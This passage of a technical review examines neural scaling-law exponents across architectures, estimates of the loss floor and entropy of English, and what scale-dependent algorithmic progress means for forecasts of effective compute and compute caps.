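Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped Transformers to change only the coefficients, especially the one for depth, as long as the mechanisms stay the same. A design that changed a mechanism could have different exponents. For example, if successive layers approximated one smooth transformation instead of averaging out errors, the depth penalty would fall as 1/ℓ³. The best width would then grow as the cube of the depth, α would be 3/7, and γ would rise from 0.167 to 0.188. The exponents could also differ in a network wide enough to give every feature its own direction, or in one that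 doesn't use softmax. Liu and Gore mention preliminary evidence that other sets of exponents exist.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore compared their formula with three collections of training runs. The evidence is strongest for the time exponent. They measured the loss of the eight public Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at 13 points in training. When they let the exponent vary for four of these models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

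The evidence for width and depth is weaker. After removing the time term and leaving out the two smallest Pythia models, Liu and Gore had six losses to estimate two coefficients and a floor from. Hoffmann's data provide more widths and depths, but they excluded runs with too little training. In the Farseer models, width is exactly proportional to depth, so those runs can't separate the two terms. The main fits also hold the exponents at their predicted values, so a good fit shows that those values are compatible with the data, but not that other values would fit worse.

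Some measurements don't match the theory. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted Hoffmann's data separately for each model size and found that β varied from about 0.3 to 0.6, averaging 0.41. It also trained two-layer Transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048 on educational web pages. Most of their parameters are in the embedding table, so N grows only slightly faster than width. A penalty of 1/w would therefore make α about 0.8 or 0.9, but the average was 0.35. The narrowest models may be too small for the law to apply, though allowing that exception makes the law harder to test.

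The predicted γ of 0.167 lies between the values from Hoffmann et al. and Besiroglu et al. However, Porian et al., Gundlach et al., Chen et al. and Merrill et al. all found lower values for ordinary Transformers, between about 0.09 and 0.12. This may be partly because Liu and Gore's formula is meant for large, well-trained models, and many of these runs were small. A poorly estimated floor could also account for part of the difference.

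### Feature learning on hard tasks

The third approach concerns how well the network suits the task. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) compares two kinds of training. In lazy training, the features the network computes from its input stay as they were at random initialization, and only the weights that combine them change. In feature learning, the features also change.

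In their simplified two-layer model, the loss under lazy training falls with time as t^(−r), where a smaller r means that the initial features suit the task less well. With feature learning, the exponent becomes

2r/(1 + r) if r is less than 1

and stays at r otherwise. If r is 0.3, the exponent rises to 0.46, and for the hardest tasks it nearly doubles. The reason is that the network learns faster as its weights grow. On an easy task, the weights level off, so the gain in speed is a constant factor. On a hard task, they keep growing for as long as there is more to learn, and the speed grows with them.

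The exponent for model size doesn't change, so the compute exponent γ rises by less. If r is 0.3 and the model-size exponent is 0.45, γ rises from 0.18 to 0.23. Bordelon and colleagues consider hard tasks more typical of real data than easy ones. Their experiments with small networks fitting curves and convolutional networks on images support the difference between hard and easy tasks.

Modern language models already learn features, so a new architecture can't get this gain just by learning them. But the result shows that two networks can learn the same data with different exponents, which contradicts accounts in which the data alone sets the exponent.

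### Convolutions on an artificial language

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) derives different exponents for two architectures on the same task. The task uses an artificial language in which each sentence is generated as a tree. A hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, and each of those expands into two more, until four levels of expansion give 16 visible tokens. Each symbol has m equally likely expansions, and no two symbols share an expansion. The network sees the first 15 tokens and predicts the last.

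To predict well, the network has to infer which hidden symbols produced the earlier tokens. Pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relationship to the last token, so the network can group them. This relationship weakens with each step through the tree between the pair and the last token, so it takes more examples to detect. For a Transformer, each additional level of the tree multiplies the number of examples needed by m².

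A convolutional network needs only m times as many, because it applies the same small filter at every position. Once it has learned to recognize a hidden symbol near the end of the sentence, it can recognize that symbol anywhere. It can then relate the last token to hidden symbols, which are closer to that token in the tree than the visible tokens are.

With a vocabulary of 16 tokens and an m of 4, each further level cuts the reducible loss to a quarter.

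| Levels inferred | Examples for a Transformer | Examples for a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 256 | 16 |

The numbers are relative to the examples needed for one level. The data exponent is therefore 0.5 for the Transformer and 1 for the convolutional network. This factor of two also holds for other values of m and vocabulary size.

Training runs matched both predictions. The Transformer was trained with Adam and the convolutional network with SGD, but switching the Transformer to SGD changed only the constant, not the slope. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained a network with local filters that differ between positions. Its loss matched the convolutional network's for the first two drops, then followed the Transformer's slope. They conclude that the convolutional network's advantage comes mainly from sharing weights between positions. But Transformers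 also use the same matrices at every position, so the advantage probably requires both sharing and locality.

The task heavily favours the convolutional network, whose filter width matches the tree's branching factor and which has one layer per level of the tree. The Transformer has no feed-forward layers and is trained to predict only the last token of each sentence, whereas a language model is trained to predict every token. The experiment shows that architecture can change an exponent, even by a factor of two, but not which architecture suits real text best.

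Wang cites a less artificial case, a 2026 study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the problem's symmetries into these networks changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

### Random walks and simplified language

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. Its simplest dataset consists of random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 connections. Each step follows one of the current node's connections, chosen with equal probability, and a two-layer Transformer predicts the next node. Nearly all nodes have a similar number of connections, so the data has no long tail of rare patterns.

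The loss still followed power laws, with an α of 1.03 and a β of 0.75. On the data axis, an exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error of the power law. A scaling law therefore does not require skills with power-law frequencies.

This is weaker evidence about the exponents of language models. Learning the walk amounts to estimating a table of probabilities, and counting alone gives an error that falls as 1/D. Most tasks of this kind will show some power law, so finding one is little evidence of where the exponent for text comes from.

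A second set of experiments addresses that question by keeping the two-layer Transformer and making the text gradually more realistic. In the simplest text, each token depends only on the previous one. Small Transformers trained on real text generate the next two versions.

| Training text | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
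| Written by a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web pages | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Changing only the data halved α. Liu and Gore cite this work as evidence that the power laws don't come from the data, but the shift in α is hard to reconcile with exponents that stay fixed when the data change. Their best defence is that the simplest text is too unpredictable for the one-third law, since its estimated floor is 5.4 nats, compared with 3.2 for real text. β stayed stable, which fits their account better, although its value is closer to 1/2 than to 1/3.

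The value of about 0.5 for real text comes from models that use maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates with width. With standard settings, α was 0.35. If the difference is real, training rules can change an exponent without a change in architecture. But the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and the paper calls the result preliminary.

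### The LSTM gap and changes within the Transformer family

If the data alone set the exponent, an LSTM and a Transformer trained on the same text should have the same one. The gap that Gundlach and colleagues measured, 0.067 against 0.093, would be evidence against that theory, unless the LSTM has a higher loss floor than the Transformer.

*Effective Frontiers* can fit the gap by giving the two architectures different values of g. If the Transformer's α and β are equal and the LSTM has the same β, the LSTM's α and g must each be about 0.56 times the Transformer's. But the theory gives no way to calculate g from an architecture, so it could fit almost any other gap.

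Liu and Gore's account is also compatible with the gap. LSTMs use softmax and have a limited width, but the ones in that experiment had only one layer. If the same formula applies to them, the depth penalty stays fixed and raises the floor on their loss. The measured losses were above 4 nats, where the predictions may still be too flat for the one-third law to apply.

The explanation based on the match between network and task fits the gap most naturally, because an LSTM has more difficulty using distant text. The analysis of hierarchical languages suggests that this difficulty could lower the LSTM's exponent, if each further level of structure takes it disproportionately more examples, or raise its loss floor, if it can't learn structure beyond a certain distance at all.

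A changed exponent within the Transformer family would be a more serious problem for Liu and Gore. They predict that the compute multiplier of a grown or looped Transformer eventually levels off, whereas in the fits of Chen and colleagues it keeps rising. Those fits aren't conclusive, because even the standard Transformer in that study had a γ of 0.111, a third below the predicted 1/6, so the runs may not yet have reached the range where the law applies. A stronger refutation would be an experiment in which the standard Transformer follows the one-sixth law and another Transformer scales more steeply over a wide range of compute. That result would also refute the manifold account if the manifold is a property of the data alone.

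Theories based on the match between network and task would fit either outcome, which is a weakness as long as researchers judge the match from the loss curve. Wang proposes measuring a network's internal structure first and using it to predict losses not used in the measurement. The most informative case would be two architectures where one scales better on one task and the other scales better on another. There may already be an example. Convolutional networks scaled better than Transformers on the artificial language, while Tay and colleagues found that lightweight convolutions scaled worse on web text. But the two studies used different networks and measured different exponents, so a proper test would have to train the same pair on both kinds of text.

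## Whether achievable loss has a floor

A difference in floors could explain several of the exponent gaps described so far, including the one between LSTMs and Transformers. Every source of text has an entropy, and no architecture can achieve an average loss below it. The E in a fitted scaling law only estimates this limit. An architecture or training method can also have its own limit above the entropy, so two architectures can have different floors even on the same text.

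### The entropy of the text

Suppose a certain passage continues with "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in the other 30%. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

−0.7 · ln 0.7 − 0.3 · ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

This is the entropy of the next token, and no other prediction does better. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% has an average loss of 0.76 nats. The additional 0.15 nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If p is the true probability of each token and q the model's, then

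−Σ p · ln q = −Σ p · ln p + Σ p · ln(p/q)

The loss equals the entropy of the data distribution p plus the divergence of the model's distribution q from p. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that this identity is exact for any model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. A better architecture can improve q, but it can't change p, so it can't lower the entropy.

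The limit applies to the average loss on new text from the same source. A model that has memorized the test text can go below it, which is one reason researchers measure loss on unseen text.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) used this identity to interpret the floor in a fitted scaling law as an estimate of the data's entropy and the power-law term as an estimate of the divergence. This interpretation assumes that a Transformer with unlimited data and size would match the true distribution exactly.

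Their results for small images support this reading. They estimated the floor from loss against model size and again from loss against compute. For 8-by-8-pixel images, the estimates were 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token. Their formula implies that a billion-parameter model has only about 4 nats of reducible loss per image, compared with an entropy of about 600. For computer-generated mathematics problems, however, the two estimates were 0.28 and 0.14. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate, even with results from GPT-3.

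### Measuring the entropy of English

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter of a text. From the number of guesses they needed, he calculated that a letter carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the reader knows the previous 100 characters. (A bit is 0.69 nats.)

According to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025), Shannon thought the entropy levelled off at around 100 characters of context, but Hilberg later argued that Shannon's data also fitted a steady decline with the square root of the context length. If that decline continued, the entropy per character would approach zero in very long texts.

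Scheibner and colleagues repeated the guessing game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text from C4, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, though much more slowly than results at short contexts would suggest. On poetry, it seemed to level off. The entropy of English therefore depends on the kind of text and how much of it the reader has seen. For a fixed kind of text and context length, the loss has a floor, but nobody knows how low that floor would be with unlimited context.

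A model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy of the text, as *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) notes. The paper measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token, so the entropy of its text is at most 2.56 and may be lower by an unknown amount. To estimate the floor itself, researchers have to extrapolate a scaling law.

### Published estimates

Gundlach and colleagues compiled most of the estimates below. One comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues of training with limited data.

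| Study | Training text | Vocabulary | Fitted E (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | MassiveText | 32,000 | 1.69 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | same runs | same | 1.82 |
| Liu and Gore | same runs | same | 1.76 to 1.79 |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb | about 50,000 | 1.68 to 2.01 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | C4 | about 50,000 | 1.87 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | C4 | about 50,000 | 1.9 |

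These values are plausible. At 4 to 5 characters per token, a floor of 1.8 nats per token equals 0.5 to 0.65 bits per character. That is near the bottom of Shannon's range, as expected for models that use far more than 100 characters of context.

However, the estimates are not precise. The first three rows describe the same experiments and so estimate the same entropy, but their values differ by up to 0.13 nats. Liu and Gore got 1.762 when they fitted the data by model size and 1.785 when they fitted it by width and depth. The gap is several times the statistical error they report for either value.

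A 0.13-nat difference in the estimated floor greatly changes how much compute is needed to reach a loss near it. With Hoffmann's constants, a compute-optimal model reaches a loss of 1.80 nats at a little under 10^26 FLOP, but no amount of compute is enough with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, which put the floor above 1.80 nats.

### Why the fits disagree

Over a limited range, a higher floor combined with a higher exponent produces almost the same curve as a lower floor with a lower exponent. Take these two laws:

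L = 1.6 + 1.40 · (C/10^18)^(−0.12)

L = 1.8 + 1.21 · (C/10^18)^(−0.153)

From 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP, the two curves never differ by more than about 0.012 nats, which is less than the variation between random seeds that Kaplan and colleagues reported. An experimenter working only in that range could hardly tell them apart, but at 10^25 FLOP they differ by 0.10 nats.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how serious this problem is. They searched for the full range of parameter values that fit the data about equally well, rather than a single best fit. On an artificial ladder, they found two laws with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. When the laws were extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

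They also examined four published ladders, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. Laws that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit. Its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better software would help, but the artificial example shows that it wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

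*Skaling* and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) both report that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get less accurate the further they extend from the fitted runs.

Fitted floors can also have an implausible order. In the separate fits by Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent network without attention had the lowest floor, but a fixed-size memory should not allow a lower loss than full access to the text.

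A fit can even produce a floor where none should exist. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that reconstruct another model's internal activity. A large enough network could do this perfectly, so the researchers expected no floor, yet a law without one fitted substantially worse. The paper suggests that some of the activity has little structure, so the error on it falls extremely slowly. On random noise, the exponent for network size was only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for the activity of GPT-2, an earlier language model.

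At an exponent of 0.04, making a network ten times as large removes only 9% of the error. Error that shrinks this slowly would look almost constant in an ordinary experiment. If some patterns in text are similarly hard to learn, a fitted E includes the loss from them, and the true entropy is lower than E.

A scaling law with no floor predicts that loss keeps falling towards zero, so it must eventually fail at any context length where text has positive entropy. The trend that Henighan and colleagues quote for GPT-3, for example, has no floor and an exponent of 0.048. If it continued, the loss would reach 1 nat at about 3 × 10^28 FLOP and keep falling. A law without a floor can still fit well at losses far above the floor, because the actual curve bends gradually.

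### When an architecture has a higher limit

A model's average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the text it can see. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) apply this limit to each token position in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*. If training succeeds, the loss at each position approaches the entropy of that token given the tokens before it. More context can lower that entropy but never raise it.

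Greater width, more layers and longer training can't make up for useful information that lies outside the context.

The single floor that Gundlach and colleagues assume is therefore reasonable for models with the same context length. The true floor should be higher for their 128-token sequences than for the longer ones in most other studies, yet their estimate of 1.9 is close to the 1.87 that Muennighoff and colleagues found on the same dataset. Either the extra context reduces loss only slightly on average, or at least one estimate is inaccurate.

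A fixed-size memory can also raise the lowest loss a model can reach. If a text repeats a long string of random tokens, a Transformer can look up the first copy, but a recurrent network can reproduce only what its memory still holds. The largest LSTM in Gundlach's experiment carries just 768 numbers from one token to the next. At 16 bits per number, one Gated DeltaNet layer in Merrill and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model could in principle store more than 500,000 random tokens, although trained networks use their memory far less efficiently.

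An LSTM's memory usually grows across a series of model sizes, since larger models are wider. Each model then has its own limit on loss, which is lower for larger models. The series as a whole may never reach a plateau, and its loss may just fall more slowly than a Transformer's, which would look like a lower exponent. Whether LSTMs appear to have a lower exponent or a higher floor therefore depends partly on how the experimenter scales them.

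Keeping the number of layers fixed can have a similar effect. In Liu and Gore's fit to the Chinchilla runs, limited depth adds 2.98/ℓ nats to the loss of a Transformer with ℓ layers. If 10-layer models grew only in width, their loss would level off about 0.3 nats above the floor for models that also got deeper.

These restrictions don't give grown Transformers or mixtures of experts a different limit from ordinary Transformers, as long as they all see the same context and can keep growing in width and depth. If their fitted floors differ, the cause is probably slow progress toward the limit or an uncertain fit, unless training fails to find the best predictions that one of these designs can represent.

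### Limits set by data and training methods

Too little training text also produces a limit above the entropy, because a larger model can't remove the data penalty.

Unlike the entropy, this limit can change with the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train when text is scarce but compute is not, mainly in experiments with 200 million tokens. With standard settings, adding parameters and repeating the data eventually caused overfitting and raised the loss. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as models grew and followed a power law towards a floor.

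"Pre-training under infinite compute" trained several models independently and averaged their predictions. This ensemble had a lower loss floor than a single model of unlimited size, because the individual models make partly different errors. The best combination of methods reached a floor that the baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much data to match. The entropy of the text had not changed, so the methods lowered only the part of the loss caused by limited data. A floor fitted to one training recipe therefore need not apply to another.

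Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between the limit and the rate of approach. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the share of held-out problems a model solved, R, as training compute increased. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

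R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. (These A and B are unrelated to the ones in the Chinchilla formula.)

Some choices changed the ceiling, A. For example, calculating the output layer's scores with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Other choices, including the order of the problems and how the program averaged and normalized the training signal, mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. A method that performs better early in training can therefore have a lower ceiling, just as a steeper scaling law can start with higher loss. But this ceiling is a success rate under one training recipe, and it is not directly related to the entropy of text.

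### A floor on loss is not a ceiling on capability

Most of the entropy of text comes from choices that a writer could reasonably have made differently. A model can't predict with certainty which name a novelist will give a character, but it can write a good novel without doing so. Even a perfect predictor would have a substantial loss on such tokens.

Average loss also gives very little weight to rare tokens that matter a great deal. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a difficult calculation, and a better model raises the probability of the correct result from 10% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats, but the average falls by only 0.0002, far less than the variation between random seeds.

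Small reductions in loss matter more when a task has many steps. If a solution depends on 100 tokens that all have to be right, raising the probability of each from 98% to 99% lowers the loss on those tokens by only 0.01 nats each, but increases the chance of complete success from 13% to 37%.

Scheibner and colleagues found a related pattern in real text. As models saw more context, they became almost certain about a growing share of tokens but remained uncertain about many others. Average loss combines both groups, so an average close to the floor doesn't show which tokens models could still predict better.

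The floor also changes with the data. Henighan and colleagues estimated different floors for the same images at different resolutions, from 3.12 nats per token at 8 by 8 pixels to 2.20 at 32 by 32. Similarly, more predictable text, such as worked calculations, would have lower entropy than poetry. Changing the training mix therefore changes the floor, and two models trained on different mixes could both reach their floors but have very different abilities.

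Entropy does limit performance on some tasks. If the task is to predict one person's subjective choice and the available information leaves that choice uncertain, no model can be reliably right. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* recommends that a firm that needs higher quality than this limit allows redefine the task so that the automated part excludes the subjective choice.

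### Downstream scores near the floor

The most direct evidence on performance near the floor comes from image models. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate 32-by-32-pixel images, then trained them further to classify pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Classification loss kept falling as a power law with model size, even among models whose generative loss was already levelling off. Henighan's team concluded that the last part of the reducible loss may contain important information about what an image shows. The result doesn't establish the same pattern for language, where researchers don't know how close current models are to the floor.

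For language models, Gadre and colleagues fitted the average error on a set of benchmark tasks as an exponential function of loss. In that fit, each equal reduction in loss lowers the error by more than the last. If the relationship held down to the loss floor, the final tenth of a nat would lower the error the most, and models trained on the same data would reach a minimum error at the floor. This is an extrapolation, because the losses they measured were well above any plausible floor.

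Models with similar average losses can also differ in ability. The two 7-billion-parameter models in *Olmo Hybrid* differed in loss by only about 0.03 nats, but which one did better on RULER depended on the context length.

Across model families, training data and design help predict performance even when size and training length are known. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, used details of 92 open models to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Including features of the architecture and training data improved the predictions by 3% to 28% compared with using only the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Models trained on about 15% to 25% code best balanced performance on language and programming tasks. These are correlations among existing models, and the study did not examine losses near a floor, but they show why forecasting loss alone is not enough to forecast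 ability.

Loss would also become a weaker guide for developers if models did approach the floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that, under the Chinchilla formula, every reasonable division of compute between model size and data gives nearly the same loss near the floor. Developers would have to choose between designs by testing them on the tasks they care about.

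## What the exponent question means for forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters often combine larger training budgets and better methods into one quantity, effective compute. It equals training compute times the methods' compute multiplier over an older reference. If the methods are 100 times as efficient as the reference, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^26.

To project effective compute, a forecaster has to know why the multiplier grows. It could grow with time, because researchers keep inventing things, or with compute, because a few inventions work better at larger scales. Time and compute have risen together for more than a decade, so the historical record offers little evidence for choosing between the two explanations. They give different forecasts only if compute stops growing at its usual pace.

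### A multiplier that depends only on the date

A widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the losses of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with model size and data replaced by effective versions:

N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y0))

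Y is the date of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are rates of progress. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is

C_eff = C · e^((a + b)(Y − Y0))

The multiplier depends only on the date, so a small university model and the largest commercial model of the same year get the same multiplier.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolate this kind of trend to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues give this figure for 2012 to 2023, the years the dataset covers. Training compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, a little under two thirds of that growth came from using more compute.

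Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation in held-out results, compared with about 91% for the preferred version, so the data don't rule out a changing exponent. They warn that the 22,000 figure doesn't account for scale dependence, and that no comparison in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000.

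### Developers who choose compute to suit their methods

The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption can bias the result, because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

A developer with unusually good methods might be able to release the leading model without much data, and so not collect more. Its low loss on a modest dataset would make data look less useful than it is, and the fit would underestimate the data exponent β. The rate of progress in using data is the yearly improvement divided by β, so underestimating β makes progress look too fast. If the developers with the best methods also have the most data, the fit overestimates β and progress looks too slow.

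Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, the estimated rate was 93% if the correlation between data and the quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% if it was +0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is large. Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, though Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure and lists selection as only one possible cause of the gap.

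The ninefold figure is probably much too high. The experiments subtracted a floor and Ho and colleagues mostly didn't, which lowers their β for reasons unrelated to selection. This also lowers the yearly improvement by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two hardly changes. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the total from 22,000 to its ninth root, about 3, which is less than the gain of 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured between an LSTM and a modern Transformer even in very small models.

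Later estimates rely mostly on benchmark scores and are higher. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed them for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a tenfold gain per year once all training is counted, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a range of 2-fold to 6-fold. These estimates don't settle whether the gains depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, reports having too few suitable models across different amounts of compute to test this.

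### Rebuilding the total from separate inventions

Whitfill recommends experiments in which the researcher, not the developer, decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues did this with their LSTM and Transformer ladders. They combined the results with a calculation about the Chinchilla formula and a published figure for mixtures of experts to reconstruct the gain from 2012 to 2023 piece by piece. They evaluated the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a typical notable model in 2023.

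| Change | Multiplier | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer, sized by Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's division of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All gains treated as constant, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are in logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes whose multipliers grow with compute account for 88% of the total. By this estimate, most other architecture work before 2024 contributed little to training efficiency. In small models, however, the total gain is much lower. At a loss of 5.3 nats, the measured gain is a factor of 7.9, and generous allowances for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers raise it to only about 76.

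For the first two rows, Gundlach and colleagues assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice until Chinchilla appeared, and they acknowledge that nobody knows this for many models. If developers had divided their compute well from the start, the 3.7 would move into the first row and the total would not change.

The total is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues widened and narrowed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25%. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they instead kept the fitted constant, which is the height of the curve at 1 FLOP, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too pessimistic, because changing the curve's slope around a point so far below the compute they tested also moves it away from the losses they measured. The first test represents the uncertainty fairly, and its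 range corresponds to gains of 1.75-fold to 2.6-fold a year over eleven years.

The share of the total that comes from the two scale-dependent changes varies less than the total itself. If the constant gains stay at 2.6, that share is 85% at the low end and 91% at the high end. A forecaster can therefore rely more on the claim that scale-dependent changes dominated than on any particular estimate of their size, provided that the LSTM really has a lower exponent and not just a higher floor or worse tuning.

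Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360 with the earlier 22,000 and attribute the remaining factor of 6.5 to data, tokenizers, smaller inventions and errors in the exponents. The comparison is not exact, because a halving every eight months gives 22,000 in a little under ten years but about 93,000 in the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Using 93,000 would make the gap a factor of about 28. Both gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the extrapolation.

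The breakdown also treats the gain from mixtures of experts as constant. Tillman, writing for Forethought in August 2026, argues that this gain probably grows with compute, which would make the scale-dependent share even larger.

### Progress relative to what

If multipliers depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers that involves no new algorithmic inventions. Each model is trained with 4.1 times the compute of the one a year earlier.

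The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because each model is further along a steeper curve. It stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, so progress is zero by that measure. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful for predicting what a developer who already uses Transformers will gain from new methods.

A forecaster can project LSTM-equivalent compute along the LSTM's curve or actual compute along the Transformer's, but projecting LSTM-equivalent compute along the Transformer's curve counts the improvement in the exponent twice. On the published curves, the modern Transformer's multiplier over the LSTM grows as C^0.388, so its LSTM-equivalent compute grows as C^1.388. Raising that to the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 gives C^0.093, which already has the Transformer's own exponent.

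Forecasters run the same risk when they take a threefold or tenfold yearly gain from historical data and add it to expected compute growth. If part of the past gain came from compute growth, that part will continue only while compute grows, and the scaling slope of current models may already include it.

### Data against model recipes

The breakdown leaves out data, which may have mattered more than any change to the model since 2019. Gundlach and colleagues mention newer text collections as a possible source of larger gains. A small-scale experiment from September 2026 tested this by combining model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe with OpenWebText, and the newest was OLMo 2 with UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered collection.

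Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the experimenters scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

The two gains overlap. Their product is 44-fold, but the joint gain was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the gains from separate improvements to the model can't be multiplied, although noise in the benchmark scores may explain part of the shortfall here.

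The factor of 3.7 is consistent with the much larger gains in the historical breakdown, because the experiment leaves out the two changes responsible for them, the switch to the Transformer and the better division of compute between model size and data. The 2019 recipe was already a Transformer, and the experimenters searched for the best division in every combination. The factor therefore reflects roughly the later components that Gundlach and colleagues also found to produce only small gains.

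A test at 10^19 FLOP can also miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Some changes to normalization and initialization mainly stop large training runs from failing, which doesn't help models too small to have that problem. Other architecture changes make long contexts practical. An improvement that raises the exponent by 5% but breaks even at 10^19 FLOP would show no benefit in this experiment, yet at 10^25 FLOP it would be equivalent to about doubling the compute.

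Greater scale could increase or reduce the benefit of better data. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens. A compute-optimal run at 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion, but one at 10^21 FLOP needs nearly 60 billion and would have to repeat the text more than six times. That would increase the advantage of larger modern datasets. Filtering, however, may help less as models grow. Tillman cites a paper which finds that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all, since a large model can learn from poor text without losing much of what it learns from good text.

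### Limits on training compute

Some AI governance proposals would cap the compute used in the largest training runs. Better methods weaken such a cap over time, because developers can do more with the permitted compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. It concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and that compute limits could eventually become unworkable if a dangerous model could be trained on a single consumer graphics card. A treaty proposal that Tillman discusses would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and, for the same reason, also restrict research on algorithms.

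Tillman argues that scale dependence weakens the case for restricting research. If past efficiency gains came largely from using a few methods at ever larger scales, a cap on training compute would stop that part of the growth without restrictions on research. He uses an earlier version of the Gundlach study, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 when training budgets grew as they actually did, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

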